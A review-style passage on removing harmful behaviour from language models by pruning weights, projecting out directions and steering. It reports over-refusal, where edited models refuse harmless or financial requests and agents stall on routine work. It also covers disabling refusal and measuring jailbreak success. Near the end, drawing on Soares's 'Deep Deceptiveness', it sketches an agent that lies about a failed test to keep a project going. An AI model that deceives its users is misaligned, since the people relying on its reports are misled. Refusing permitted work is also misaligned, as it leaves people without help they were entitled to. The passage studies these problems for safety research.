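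Two controls test whether the choice of weights matters. Deleting random weights, matched to the chosen ones in number and size, changed neither harmfulness nor ability. This is weak evidence that the choice matters, because deleting almost any 80,000 weights from a model with 8 billion would have little effect. The other control keeps the top-ranked weights and deletes the same number from just below them in the ranking. This reduced harmfulness less than deleting the top-ranked weights did, and the difference was larger for stronger attacks and larger models. In Llama, deleting the lower-ranked weights also did more damage to instruction following. In the Qwen models, it did less damage to ability but had a much smaller effect on harmfulness. The top-ranked weights are therefore the better ones to delete, although the weights just below the cutoff also contribute to harmful answers.

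The chosen weights are few but widely scattered. Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruning only a band of consecutive layers could match the full edit. Five to seven layers were enough to disable refusal. To suppress harmful answers, no band covering a quarter of the layers worked in any model, and in the Qwen models even half the layers weren't enough. An editor therefore can't limit side effects by pruning only a few layers.

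### One kind of harm or many?

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether an edit aimed at one kind of harm reduces others, using five categories: malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content. To test transfer from malware to privacy, for example, they chose which weights to prune using malware requests that didn't involve personal data, then tested the model only on privacy requests that didn't involve malware. Pruning for any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in all the others. The sets of weights for different categories also overlapped far more with each other than with the weights that matter for trivia.

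This transfer helps a developer who wants to block every kind of harmful output, because the examples needn't cover them all. It is a drawback for anyone who wants to block only some kinds. A company that publishes adult fiction might want a model that writes sex scenes but not malware, and pruning against malware would probably weaken both.

Factual knowledge was much harder to remove without damaging other abilities. Orgad and colleagues applied the same method to 1,000 trivia questions, deleting the weights that supported the model's answers. In all three models, the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. Because the method can't remove every ability separately, they conclude that its success with harmful answers reflects something about how models produce them.

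The comparison isn't quite even, though. A harmful answer only scores well if it contains specific information, so a model that has forgotten its facts will score badly whichever weights those facts depended on. The preservation set also protects factual knowledge when the target is harm, but it contains nothing related to safety, so it doesn't protect harmful answers when the target is factual knowledge. A better control would remove a narrow and harmless ability, such as writing sonnets, and then measure trivia. Orgad and colleagues accept that other abilities may be cleanly removable.

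### Producing harm and recognising it

A model that can't write malware may still need to recognise it, for instance to moderate what other people post. Orgad and colleagues therefore asked the pruned models whether requests were harmful and why, and included harmless counterparts for comparison.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Says that a harmful request is harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
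| Says that a harmless request is harmless | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Refuses to explain | 50% → 100% | 1% → 99% |

The first three rows, measured with refusal bypassed, support the main claim that producing harm and understanding it depend on largely different weights. Harmfulness fell almost to zero, but the models could still explain reasonably well why a request was dangerous. The separation also holds in the other direction, because deleting the weights behind refusal made the models more willing to give harmful answers without reducing their ability to write them.

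Orgad and colleagues describe detection and explanation as largely preserved, which overstates some of the results. The pruned Llama, for example, calls about a third of harmless requests harmful. The last row matters more in practice, because it shows that in normal use both pruned models refuse almost every request to explain why something is harmful. A moderator would have to get round those refusals to use the knowledge that survives.

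Detection isn't always separate from other abilities either. Orgad and colleagues found that deleting the weights that support detection in Qwen preserved most of the other abilities they tested. In Llama, stronger pruning reduced detection, trivia accuracy and coherence together until all three collapsed.

### Alignment training and model size

Comparing edits requires holding the loss of ability fixed. Orgad and colleagues varied the strength of pruning and recorded the largest fall in harmfulness that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than five percentage points. Harmfulness fell by 92 per cent in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 48 per cent in the pretrained version, which had not yet been trained to be helpful or safe. If harmfulness and accuracy had declined in proportion, a five-point drop from Llama's 69 per cent accuracy would have reduced harmfulness by only about 7 per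 cent. Harmfulness can therefore be partly separated from trivia accuracy even in the pretrained model, and the separation is much greater in the chat version, which has had alignment training.

The developers of OLMo-3-7B publish copies of the model from each stage of training, so we can see when the improvement appears. The table shows how much harmfulness falls when refusal is disabled and under a milder attack that leaves the model able to refuse.

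| Stage of training | Fall under the milder attack | Fall with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base pretraining | 37% | not tested |
| Midtraining | 46% | not tested |
| Long documents | 70% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

The second column shows two ways to lower a harmfulness score. After supervised fine-tuning, pruning raised the refusal rate from 46 to 96 per cent, and most of the benefit disappeared once refusal was disabled, so the edit was mainly making the model refuse more. After DPO, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, pruning also removed much of the model's ability to produce harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues don't claim that DPO caused this difference, because the stages differ in other ways and each builds on those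 before it.

These figures depend heavily on the permitted loss. An earlier version of the paper capped the loss at a tenth of each model's trivia accuracy, or about 4.5 points for the last two stages. Under that cap, with refusal disabled, harmfulness fell by only 37 and 29 per cent, instead of 83 and 73. A difference of about half a point in the cap more than doubled the apparent suppression, so small differences between stages aren't very reliable.

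Mistral-7B's developers trained its chat version to follow instructions but not explicitly to be safe. With refusal disabled, an edit that lowered trivia accuracy by five points reduced harmfulness by only 12 per cent. The Qwen models fit the pattern less well. Under the milder attack, the edit reduced harmfulness by 93 to 94 per cent in the pretrained versions with 14 and 32 billion weights, almost as much as in the chat versions. These pretrained models refuse many harmful requests even before the edit, and Orgad and colleagues suspect that the models' pretraining data contained examples of safe behaviour.

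Model size also seems to matter. Among the Qwen2.5 chat models, harmful answers could not be separated from useful ability at 1.5 billion weights, and at 7 billion they could be separated only with a significant loss of that ability. The models with 14 and 32 billion weights did best. But the 32-billion model did no better than the 14-billion one on this measure (94 against 96 per cent), and results from one family are weak evidence about models many times larger, so we can't conclude that a frontier model would lose even less ability when edited.

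### Removing whole directions

The most pessimistic result comes from *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which examined directions instead of single weights. It tested five models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B, and three sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights).

Some defences assume that safety training moves the weights in a few characteristic directions, which one could protect or filter. To find those directions, Ponkshe and colleagues started from the task vector for alignment,

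Δ = W_aligned − W_base.

Singular value decomposition splits each matrix of Δ into perpendicular output directions, ranked by how much of the change they account for. As in Damirchi and colleagues' method, a matrix P projects onto the chosen directions, which here are the top k.

They then trained the aligned model further on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics problems and 20 per cent harmful answers. This produced a new weight change T, which improved the model's mathematics and also made it more harmful. Removing the leading directions from that change gives

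W′ = W_aligned + (I − P)T.

The harmfulness and mathematics scores fell together as the researchers removed more of those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, removing them should have eliminated much of the new harmfulness and kept most of the new mathematical ability. Removing the leading directions lowered the mathematics score more than removing random ones did, for a similar fall in harmfulness.

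They also did the reverse, keeping only the chosen directions (PT). The table shows results for keeping half of the directions. Each cell gives the share of school mathematics problems solved, then harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Before the new training | After it | Leading half kept | Random half kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47%, 1.55 | 60%, 2.16 | 55%, 1.80 | 52%, 1.68 |
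| Qwen2.5-3B | 61%, 1.47 | 73%, 1.99 | 65%, 1.69 | 64%, 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74%, 1.30 | 81%, 1.96 | 75%, 1.60 | 75%, 1.48 |

In every model, the leading directions accounted for more of the harmfulness than random directions did. In the two smaller models, they also accounted for slightly more of the mathematical ability. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that training has a large effect along these directions, whatever its content.

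The leading directions might still matter more to harmfulness than to mathematics, which would be a weaker kind of selectivity. Each model was trained on only mathematics or only harmful answers, in separate runs. For Llama-2-7B, keeping the leading half of the directions preserved 52 per cent of the added harmfulness, compared with 25 per cent for a random half. For mathematics, the gap was smaller, at 60 and 50 per cent. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, the leading half's advantage was about the same for both, and the removal test points the other way, so any selectivity is probably too weak to be useful.

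A different set of directions might still be specific to safety, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the weight changes directly. For two sets of perpendicular, unit-length directions, stored as the columns of A and B, they calculate

overlap = (sum of the squared entries of AᵀB) ÷ (number of directions in the smaller set).

The overlap is 0 if the sets are perpendicular and 1 if they span the same space. It is 0.5 for two planes that share one line and are otherwise at right angles. The largest overlap was between the mathematics update and the harmful one. The same was true in single layers and in a model given safety training by DPO alone. This is evidence against a region of the weights devoted to safety, because alignment and harmful training should both change such a region, since one undoes the other.

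### Pruning 3 per cent

Researchers have been pruning chosen abilities out of language models since at least 2024, when Nicholas Pochinkov and Nandi Schoots proposed selective pruning in *Dissecting Language Models*. This method removes neurons that matter more for a target ability than for the model's overall performance. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar comparison to target unsafe answers, mostly in Mistral's chat models. They delete at least 3 per cent of the weights, thousands of times the share that Orgad and colleagues delete.

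The method first collects safe and unsafe answers from the model. It then scores each weight by multiplying the weight's size by the activity of its input during unsafe answers, and dividing by the same product for safe answers. The weight's size is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it nearly cancels. For example, if an input has an activity of 6 on unsafe answers and 2 on safe ones, a weight of 0.5 on that input scores 3 ÷ 1 = 3, and a weight of 0.1 scores 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. The score therefore depends mostly on the input, and nearly every weight on a high-scoring input ranks highly.

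Si and colleagues prune one matrix at a time. They delete a tenth of the weights in the highest-scoring matrix, measure again, and repeat until they have deleted 3 per cent of all weights. A slower version, beam search, keeps the five best candidates at each step. In every Mistral chat model, the search selected only the output weights of attention modules and the second matrix of feed-forward blocks.

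Pruning by beam search raised Mistral-7B's refusal rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 55.7 to 93.2 per cent. The next table compares this pruning with other methods. The last column is the score on MT-Bench, in which a language model gives answers to open-ended questions a mark out of 10.

| Version of Mistral-7B | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
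| Unedited | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| 3% pruned from every matrix at once | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Pruned one matrix at a time | 1.7% | 46.0% | 6.96 |
| Pruned with beam search | 1.2% | 46.0% | 7.13 |
| Long safety prompt | 0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |
| Circuit breaking | 0% | 100% | 8.16 |

The MT-Bench score fell by almost a full point and the refusal rate for harmless requests doubled, although Si and colleagues describe the loss of utility as minimal. The harmless requests in this test deliberately resemble harmful ones, so the test overstates how often an ordinary user would be refused. Even so, the edit isn't selective, because the edited model refuses 46 per cent of these requests.

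The safety prompt led to fewer unsafe answers and a higher MT-Bench score than pruning, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests and added 775 tokens to every input. For anyone who controls the prompt, these results don't clearly favour pruning.

How the deletions are distributed across the matrices also matters. Pruning the same 3 per cent evenly from every matrix nearly ruined the model and removed much less of the unsafe behaviour.

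Two larger Mistral models lost a similar amount of utility, but their refusals of harmless requests rose less. In Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion weights, unsafe answers fell from 24.2 to 4.3 per cent, the MT-Bench score fell from 8.78 to 7.67, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.7 to 25.3 per cent. In Mistral-Small, which has about 23 billion weights, unsafe answers fell from 15.8 to 3.8 per cent, the MT-Bench score fell from 8.90 to 8.06, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 16.3 to 24.3 per cent.

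### Why the results disagree

Harmful answers and mathematics can depend on different weights and still share every output direction. Suppose a model's weight matrix is the sum of two matrices: H, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which harmful answers depend on, and M, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which mathematics depends on. Projecting out any single output direction removes half of H and half of M, measured by the sum of their squared entries. Setting the two diagonal weights to zero instead removes all of H and leaves M unchanged.

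The findings of Orgad and Ponkshe can therefore both be right. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* rules out at most a clean separation by directions, and doesn't show that single weights are equally entangled. The toy matrices show only that the two findings can hold together. Harmful and useful computations in a real model may not divide so neatly.

The two groups also edited different things. Orgad and colleagues removed an ability that had developed throughout training, while Ponkshe and colleagues tried to filter harm out of a recent update that taught mathematics and harm in the same run. Their mathematics scores mostly measure how much of the new skill the model kept, not how much the edit damaged old skills. Even after the strongest filtering, all three Qwen models in the table scored at least as well as before the new training.

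They choose directions without considering what mathematics needs, whereas Orgad and colleagues spare the weights that ordinary answers rely on. This probably makes a large difference, because the edits by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues and by Damirchi and colleagues also did less damage when they left out whatever other tasks share.

The kind of ordinary material also matters. Si and colleagues collected their safe answers by giving the model unsafe prompts, so many of those answers are presumably refusals. Comparing against refusals would protect the weights used for refusing, but not those used for mathematics or creative writing. This could explain why their models became so much more cautious.

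Alignment training explains some of the gap between the two pruning methods. Si and colleagues worked mostly with Mistral models, and Orgad and colleagues found it harder to remove harmful answers without losing ability in Mistral-7B than in the other chat models they tested. The two groups used slightly different releases of Mistral-7B, but neither result suggests that it can be suppressed with little loss of ability. Alignment training explains less about the directions study, because its main experiments also started from aligned models.

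Model size better explains that study's results. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, and Orgad and colleagues also found poor separability at 1.5 billion and a significant loss of useful ability at 7 billion. The two studies may therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, at least about small Qwen models. But size can't fully explain the results, since pruning worked well on Llama-3.1-8B and, within a five-point budget, on the later stages of OLMo-3-7B.

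A direct test would apply both kinds of edit to the same models, with the same preservation set and the same harmful requests. Qwen2.5-14B would be a good first model. If projecting out directions still reduced mathematical ability and harm together in that model, while pruning didn't, the form of the edit would be the main cause. If both worked, the earlier failure probably had more to do with size.

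### What the benchmarks miss

In the comparison of Mistral edits, circuit breaking, which trains a model to produce disrupted output in response to harmful requests, slightly raised the MT-Bench score, from 8.07 to 8.16. But the same model refused all the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Anyone who looked only at unsafe answers and MT-Bench would have concluded that the method had not reduced the model's useful ability.

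Orgad and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked their pruned models ordinary questions about personal finance. Legitimate requests on this subject resemble ones that models learn to refuse, such as requests for help with insider trading.

| Model | Long answers | Answers with an apology | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% → 12.1% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.7% → 93.3% | 0% → 73.0% | 0% → 1.4% |
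| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.8% → 89.7% | 0% → 45.9% | 0% → 0.5% |

Llama lost four points on trivia and became nearly useless as a source of financial advice. The Qwen models usually apologised and then answered, which is irritating but leaves them much more useful. The benchmark scores don't show this difference, because the two families lost almost the same amount on trivia and general reasoning.

The measured damage can differ even between general benchmarks, so testing only trivia can miss some of it. When Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights that let Qwen2.5-14B detect harmful requests, trivia accuracy fell from 69 to 66 per cent, while the average on the six reasoning and reading tests fell from 66 to 51. Some of those tests require a yes-or-no judgement, as the detection test does, so the edit may have damaged the general ability to make such judgements. Another edit to Qwen2.5-14B, against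 emergent misalignment, caused a significant drop in its coding scores, even though the examples used to choose the weights were about extreme sports.

Rare skills are especially easy to lose without noticing. Suppose a skill affects one token in 10,000 of ordinary text, and an edit raises the loss on those tokens by 5, which makes the right token about 150 times less likely. The skill is practically gone, but the average loss rises by only 0.0005 and a perplexity of 7.1 becomes about 7.104, a change too small to stand out. A preservation set of 412 general instructions is also unlikely to cover a minor language, an old programming language or an unusual legal procedure.

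Most of the tests described here consist of one question and one answer, so they can miss small losses that accumulate over long tasks. Many people now use models as agents, which work through such tasks by running programs, reading the results and deciding what to do next. If an edit lowers the success rate at each step from 99.5 to 99 per cent, a short test would barely detect the change, but the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake falls from 61 to 37 per cent, assuming that the steps are independent. Agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which reduces the effect unless the edit has also damaged that ability.

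Excessive caution accumulates in the same way. An agent that maintains a company's computers has to handle passwords, change permissions, delete files and look for security holes. Each action resembles something models learn to refuse, and one unnecessary refusal can stop the whole job. A useful test would therefore compare how many whole jobs of this kind the agent finishes before and after the edit.

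## Why would harmful and useful behaviour depend on the same weights?

Edits aimed at harmful answers have also damaged mathematics, coding and financial advice. One possible reason is that the model has too little room to keep concepts separate, so the directions for harmful and useful ones overlap. Another is that both kinds of behaviour use the same general skills, in which case they would share weights even if the model had unlimited room. A more precise edit might avoid the damage in the first case but not in the second.

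### How much a projection removes

Suppose an editor projects out a direction r, and the model uses another direction, u, for something useful. Both have length one. Their overlap is the cosine ρ = rᵀu, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line. The projection turns u into u′ = u − ρr, whose squared length is

(u − ρr)ᵀ(u − ρr) = 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ².

The useful direction therefore keeps a length of √(1 − ρ²). But later modules still read along the original u, and uᵀu′ is only 1 − ρ², so the signal they receive shrinks more than the length does.

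| Cosine ρ | Length kept | Signal kept along the original direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 19% |

A cosine of 0.13 costs about 1 per cent of the length, and a cosine of 0.6 costs 20 per cent.

The effect on behaviour can be much larger or smaller than the loss of length, because later layers aren't linear. Consider a neuron that subtracts 0.7 from its reading of u and outputs zero if the result is negative. Before the edit it reads 1 and outputs 0.3. After an edit with ρ = 0.6 it reads 0.64 and outputs zero, so a 20 per cent loss of length removes the whole output. If the signal instead directly affects the scores for the next word, and puts the right word 5 points ahead of its only rival, the same edit cuts the lead to 3.2 and lowers the right word's probability only from 99.3 to 96.1 per cent.

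A single removed direction can't overlap heavily with many useful directions that are at right angles to each other, because the squares of its cosines with them add up to at most 1. It could have a cosine of 0.6 with at most two of them, or of 0.13 with at most 59. Removing many directions at once does more damage. Projecting out half of all the directions shortens even an unrelated direction to about 71 per cent of its length, which helps explain why broad filters removed mathematics along with harm in the safety-subspace experiments.

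### Does a model run out of room?

If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis holds, the directions for those concepts can't all be at right angles. With two activations per token, for example, a model has room for only two perpendicular directions. It can fit three by spacing them 120 degrees apart, so that each has a cosine of −0.5 with the other two. This works reasonably well if the concepts rarely occur together, but projecting out one direction shortens each of the others by 13 per cent.

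Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define a concept's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine with any other concept. If a model represents N concepts in M dimensions, and N is larger than M, a result called the Welch bound guarantees that at least one pair has an absolute cosine of

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

or more. For 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, this is 0.43.

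The bound is much less worrying for a real model, because it never exceeds 1/√M, however many concepts there are. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token in its residual stream, so the bound never requires a cosine above 1/64. Removing a harmful direction with that much overlap would shorten a useful direction by about 0.01 per cent.

Training doesn't necessarily find the most even arrangement, though. When Li and colleagues trained toy transformers with 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, the typical entanglement was about 0.8, nearly twice the minimum. But in a model with thousands of dimensions, crowding alone probably can't explain a large loss of ability. For that, some harmful and useful concepts would have to be much closer together than crowding requires.

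### Cleaner neurons than expected

Deleting a neuron removes all of its functions, so someone editing a model would like each neuron to have only one. Researchers long believed that such neurons were rare, but in late 2026 several groups argued that they are normal.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. (A neuron's two poles are its positive and negative activations.) Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on the chosen thresholds, such as how weak an activation can be and still count.

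Part of the argument comes from InceptionV1, an image model. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer, and they usually attributed this to superposition. Cammarata reports that after some ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. Neurons in the smaller versions Cammarata trained covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, but did not combine unrelated ones.

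Many neurons that seem to have unrelated functions may have developed them from a single original function. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An editor who looked only at the finished neuron might conclude that its uses were arbitrary.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons a 35-billion-weight Qwen model needs at once. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations to zero at each step raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. They found that most neurons have a single dominant use, but some "are genuinely polysemantic", meaning they have several unrelated uses.

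inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron in a larger model is easier to understand, an editor has more of them to check.

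In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still add different concepts at different times.

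These findings make the first explanation for shared weights less convincing. If most neurons have one job, an editor who deletes a neuron is less likely to remove something unrelated, and can read a description of the neuron's job beforehand. But the same job may be useful for both good and bad purposes. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An editor trying to stop the model from helping with password cracking might select this neuron, even though its only job is harmless and also helps the model answer questions about the Bible.

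Deleting that neuron alone might not do much. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Some behaviours depend on fairly small groups. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons control one grammatical behaviour. Editing a clean neuron has more predictable effects, but that neuron may be one of hundreds that contribute to a misbehaviour, each with legitimate uses.

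### Reasoning and safety

The clearest evidence of shared neurons comes from experiments on safeguards. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests so that the model was more certain to refuse them, then selected the neurons whose activity increased most between the original and rewritten versions. Setting these neurons to zero raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 13.3 per cent, as expected if they support refusal, but also lowered accuracy in mathematics by 18.2 per cent. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered the rate of harmful answers by 2.2 per cent and accuracy in mathematics by 7.3 per cent.

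The experiment shows that deleting a safeguard can damage a model's mathematical ability, but not that deleting the neurons behind a misbehaviour would do the same. Zeroing random neurons is also a fairly weak control, because neurons selected for large increases in activity are probably more active than average, and zeroing them might do more damage to almost any skill.

Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned eight models on mathematics. Training on GSM8K's worked solutions raised the rate of harmful answers by about 5 per cent on average, while training on similar questions that only required copying had almost no effect. The result depended heavily on the style of the solutions. When the solutions took shortcuts, such as looking only for confirmation of a first guess, all eight models became more harmful. When the researchers removed those shortcuts, five of the eight became less harmful than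 before training. Safety may therefore conflict more with careless reasoning than with reasoning in general.

Two behaviours that share neurons can still have different directions, because each direction combines many neurons. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues measured this in Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026). They defined the safety direction as the average activation for refusals minus the average for compliant answers, over 520 harmful requests, and the reasoning direction as the average for correct solutions minus the average for incorrect ones.

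The two directions point slightly against each other throughout the middle and later layers, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.13. That is several times larger than one would expect from two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. But by the projection formula, removing one would shorten the other by only about 1 per cent. (This is a rough estimate, because Zhu and colleagues first rescaled the activations so that they varied equally in every direction.)

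A small overlap matters more during training, because training can move activations a long way. If the reasoning direction has a cosine of −0.13 with the refusal direction, moving activations 50 units along the former also moves them 6.5 units away from refusal. After Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight model on mathematics, code and general reasoning, its activations on harmful requests had moved an average of 7.1 units away from refusal in the layers that seem to determine whether it refuses. The share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 13.3 to 25.3 per cent.

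They then repeated the training with a penalty on movement along the safety direction. The harmful share fell to 11.3 per cent, and in the smaller model it returned to its original 10 per cent. Most of the reasoning ability survived, although scores on graduate-level science questions were 2 to 4 points below the original models' scores. The models could evidently keep most of their reasoning ability without becoming more harmful.

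Zhu and colleagues found the original problem in only these two models. Runs on Gemma, Ministral and a 14-billion-weight Qwen model did not meet their criterion, which requires safety to get worse while reasoning stays the same or improves. The directions may therefore oppose each other only in some models and with some training recipes.

The directions for refusal and reasoning seem easier to separate than the neurons. In the pruning experiments on harmful answers and mathematics, however, choosing single weights worked better than choosing output directions. Neither directions nor individual neurons and weights are always better to edit, so an editor has to test both approaches on the behaviour in question.

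### Cleaning up the edit

An edit can also have side effects because it changes more than it needs to. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, studied steering vectors meant to change traits such as power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Adding these vectors also made the models easier to jailbreak. Projecting the known refusal direction out of the steering vectors helped only a little.

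They therefore used an optimisation procedure to search for a better direction to project out. The procedure adjusts the direction to restore refusals of harmful requests while keeping the intended effect of steering and avoiding extra refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average success rate of jailbreaks and the share of the intended effect that remains after cleaning.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed | Intended effect kept |
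|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 105% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 113% |

Removing one well-chosen direction from the vectors eliminated nearly all of the loss in safety and preserved most or all of the intended effect. Models using the edited vectors also resisted three types of jailbreak that the researchers had not used in the search.

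The result depends on specifying what the procedure should preserve. In a test on Llama, dropping the limits on both the intended effect and false refusals raised refusals of harmless requests by about 50 percentage points and reversed the effect of steering. Removing two directions instead of one from a power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-7B more than halved the intended effect. Li and Kasneci describe the harmful part of the vector as separable but still "tightly entangled" with the useful parts.

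They cleaned up vectors added to the activations, so their result doesn't show that the harmful and useful parts of a model's own weights are separable. It does suggest trying to find the part of a weight edit that damages mathematics or coding and removing it. Damirchi and colleagues refine task vectors in a similar way, but they identify the unwanted part by comparing the vector with other task vectors instead of measuring the part's effects.

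### When more toxic data helps

The amount of overlap may depend on how often a concept appears in the training data. Li and colleagues made one group of concepts rare in the training data for toy transformers, then gradually added examples of it. As they did, the group's entanglement fell sharply towards the level of the other concepts. A model trained on little toxic text might likewise represent toxicity poorly and mix it with other things, which would make it hard to remove without affecting them.

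To test this on a larger scale, they trained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion weights, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of posts from the unmoderated forum 4chan. These posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the mixture. They then used activation steering to reduce toxicity. The table compares the model trained on clean data with the one trained on 10 per cent 4chan posts. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the last column shows the average loss on ordinary text.

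| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model trained on toxic data was more toxic than the clean model before steering. But weak steering, which raised the loss of both models by 0.03, made it the less toxic of the two. On ToxiGen, it was less toxic under weak steering than the clean model was under strong steering. The advantage was smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, where medium steering of the toxic-data model and strong steering of the clean one gave similar toxicity and similar loss.

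Toxic data also helped other methods of reducing toxicity. After direct preference optimisation, the ToxiGen score was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the one with 10 per cent toxic data. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores were much closer, at 39.3 and 37.6. The benefit to steering peaked at 10 per cent toxic data and then shrank.

The explanation is less certain than the result. The researchers could compare toxicity with every other concept in the toy models, but they did not do this in OLMo-1B. Instead, they trained probes to detect toxic text from the activations, and the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with the most toxic data. This fits the idea that the model represents toxicity more distinctly, but it doesn't prove that toxicity shares less with useful concepts. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) gives some independent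 support, since filtering toxic text out of the training data made models worse at both recognising and producing toxicity.

None of these experiments edited the weights. If the result carries over to weight editing, a misbehaviour that was rare in training could be harder to remove than a common one. Training on harmful requests might also help explain why harmful and useful behaviour are easier to separate in aligned models, although Orgad and colleagues did not test this.

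### Deception without a deceptive part

All these explanations assume that some part of the model is specific to the misbehaviour, however mixed up it is with other things. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, argues that deception need not have such a part. Soares imagines developers who train an AI to avoid every thought they can recognise as deceptive. As the AI becomes more capable, it learns general ways of getting round obstacles, such as restating a problem in abstract terms, solving that version and applying the solution. These steps can combine into a plan that misleads the developers, even though each is harmless and useful elsewhere.

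Suppose an AI agent predicts how the listener will react to each possible message, scores the predicted outcomes, and sends the message with the highest score. Now it has to report a failed test. It predicts that an honest report will lead the user to cancel the project, which scores 2, and that a false one will let the project continue, which scores 10, so it lies. Neither the prediction nor the scoring is specific to lying. Removing the agent's ability to predict reactions would also remove an ability that a tutor could use to find the explanation a student will understand best.

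On this argument, deception is advantageous because of facts about the situation, and a sufficiently general reasoner will tend to find whatever strategy is advantageous. Removing one way of forming a deceptive plan may leave many others. Even if each neuron had one well-understood job, the plan could still be deceptive.

A defender of editing can reply that this shows only that a misbehaviour need not have a deletable part. Some do seem to have one, since editing a small share of the weights reduced harmful answers and lying. But in those experiments, someone asked for the harmful answer or told the model to lie. Soares is concerned with a model that works out for itself that deception would help, so success against these simpler behaviours is only weak evidence against the argument.

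Another reply is that an edit could change the model's aims and leave its reasoning alone. If V subtracted 9 points for leaving the user with a false belief, the false report would score 1 and the agent would tell the truth. The same general reasoning would then help it find honest plans. This might require only a small change to the weights, but the edit would have to add or strengthen something, so deletion would not be enough. The penalty would also have to apply to misleading plans that look nothing like the examples used to create it.

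Someone editing the weights might also be able to use signs of deception inside the model. To mislead someone deliberately, a model presumably has to represent both the truth and what the listener will believe, and a mismatch between the two could indicate deception. But the same mismatch occurs when a model writes a mystery novel or plays poker.

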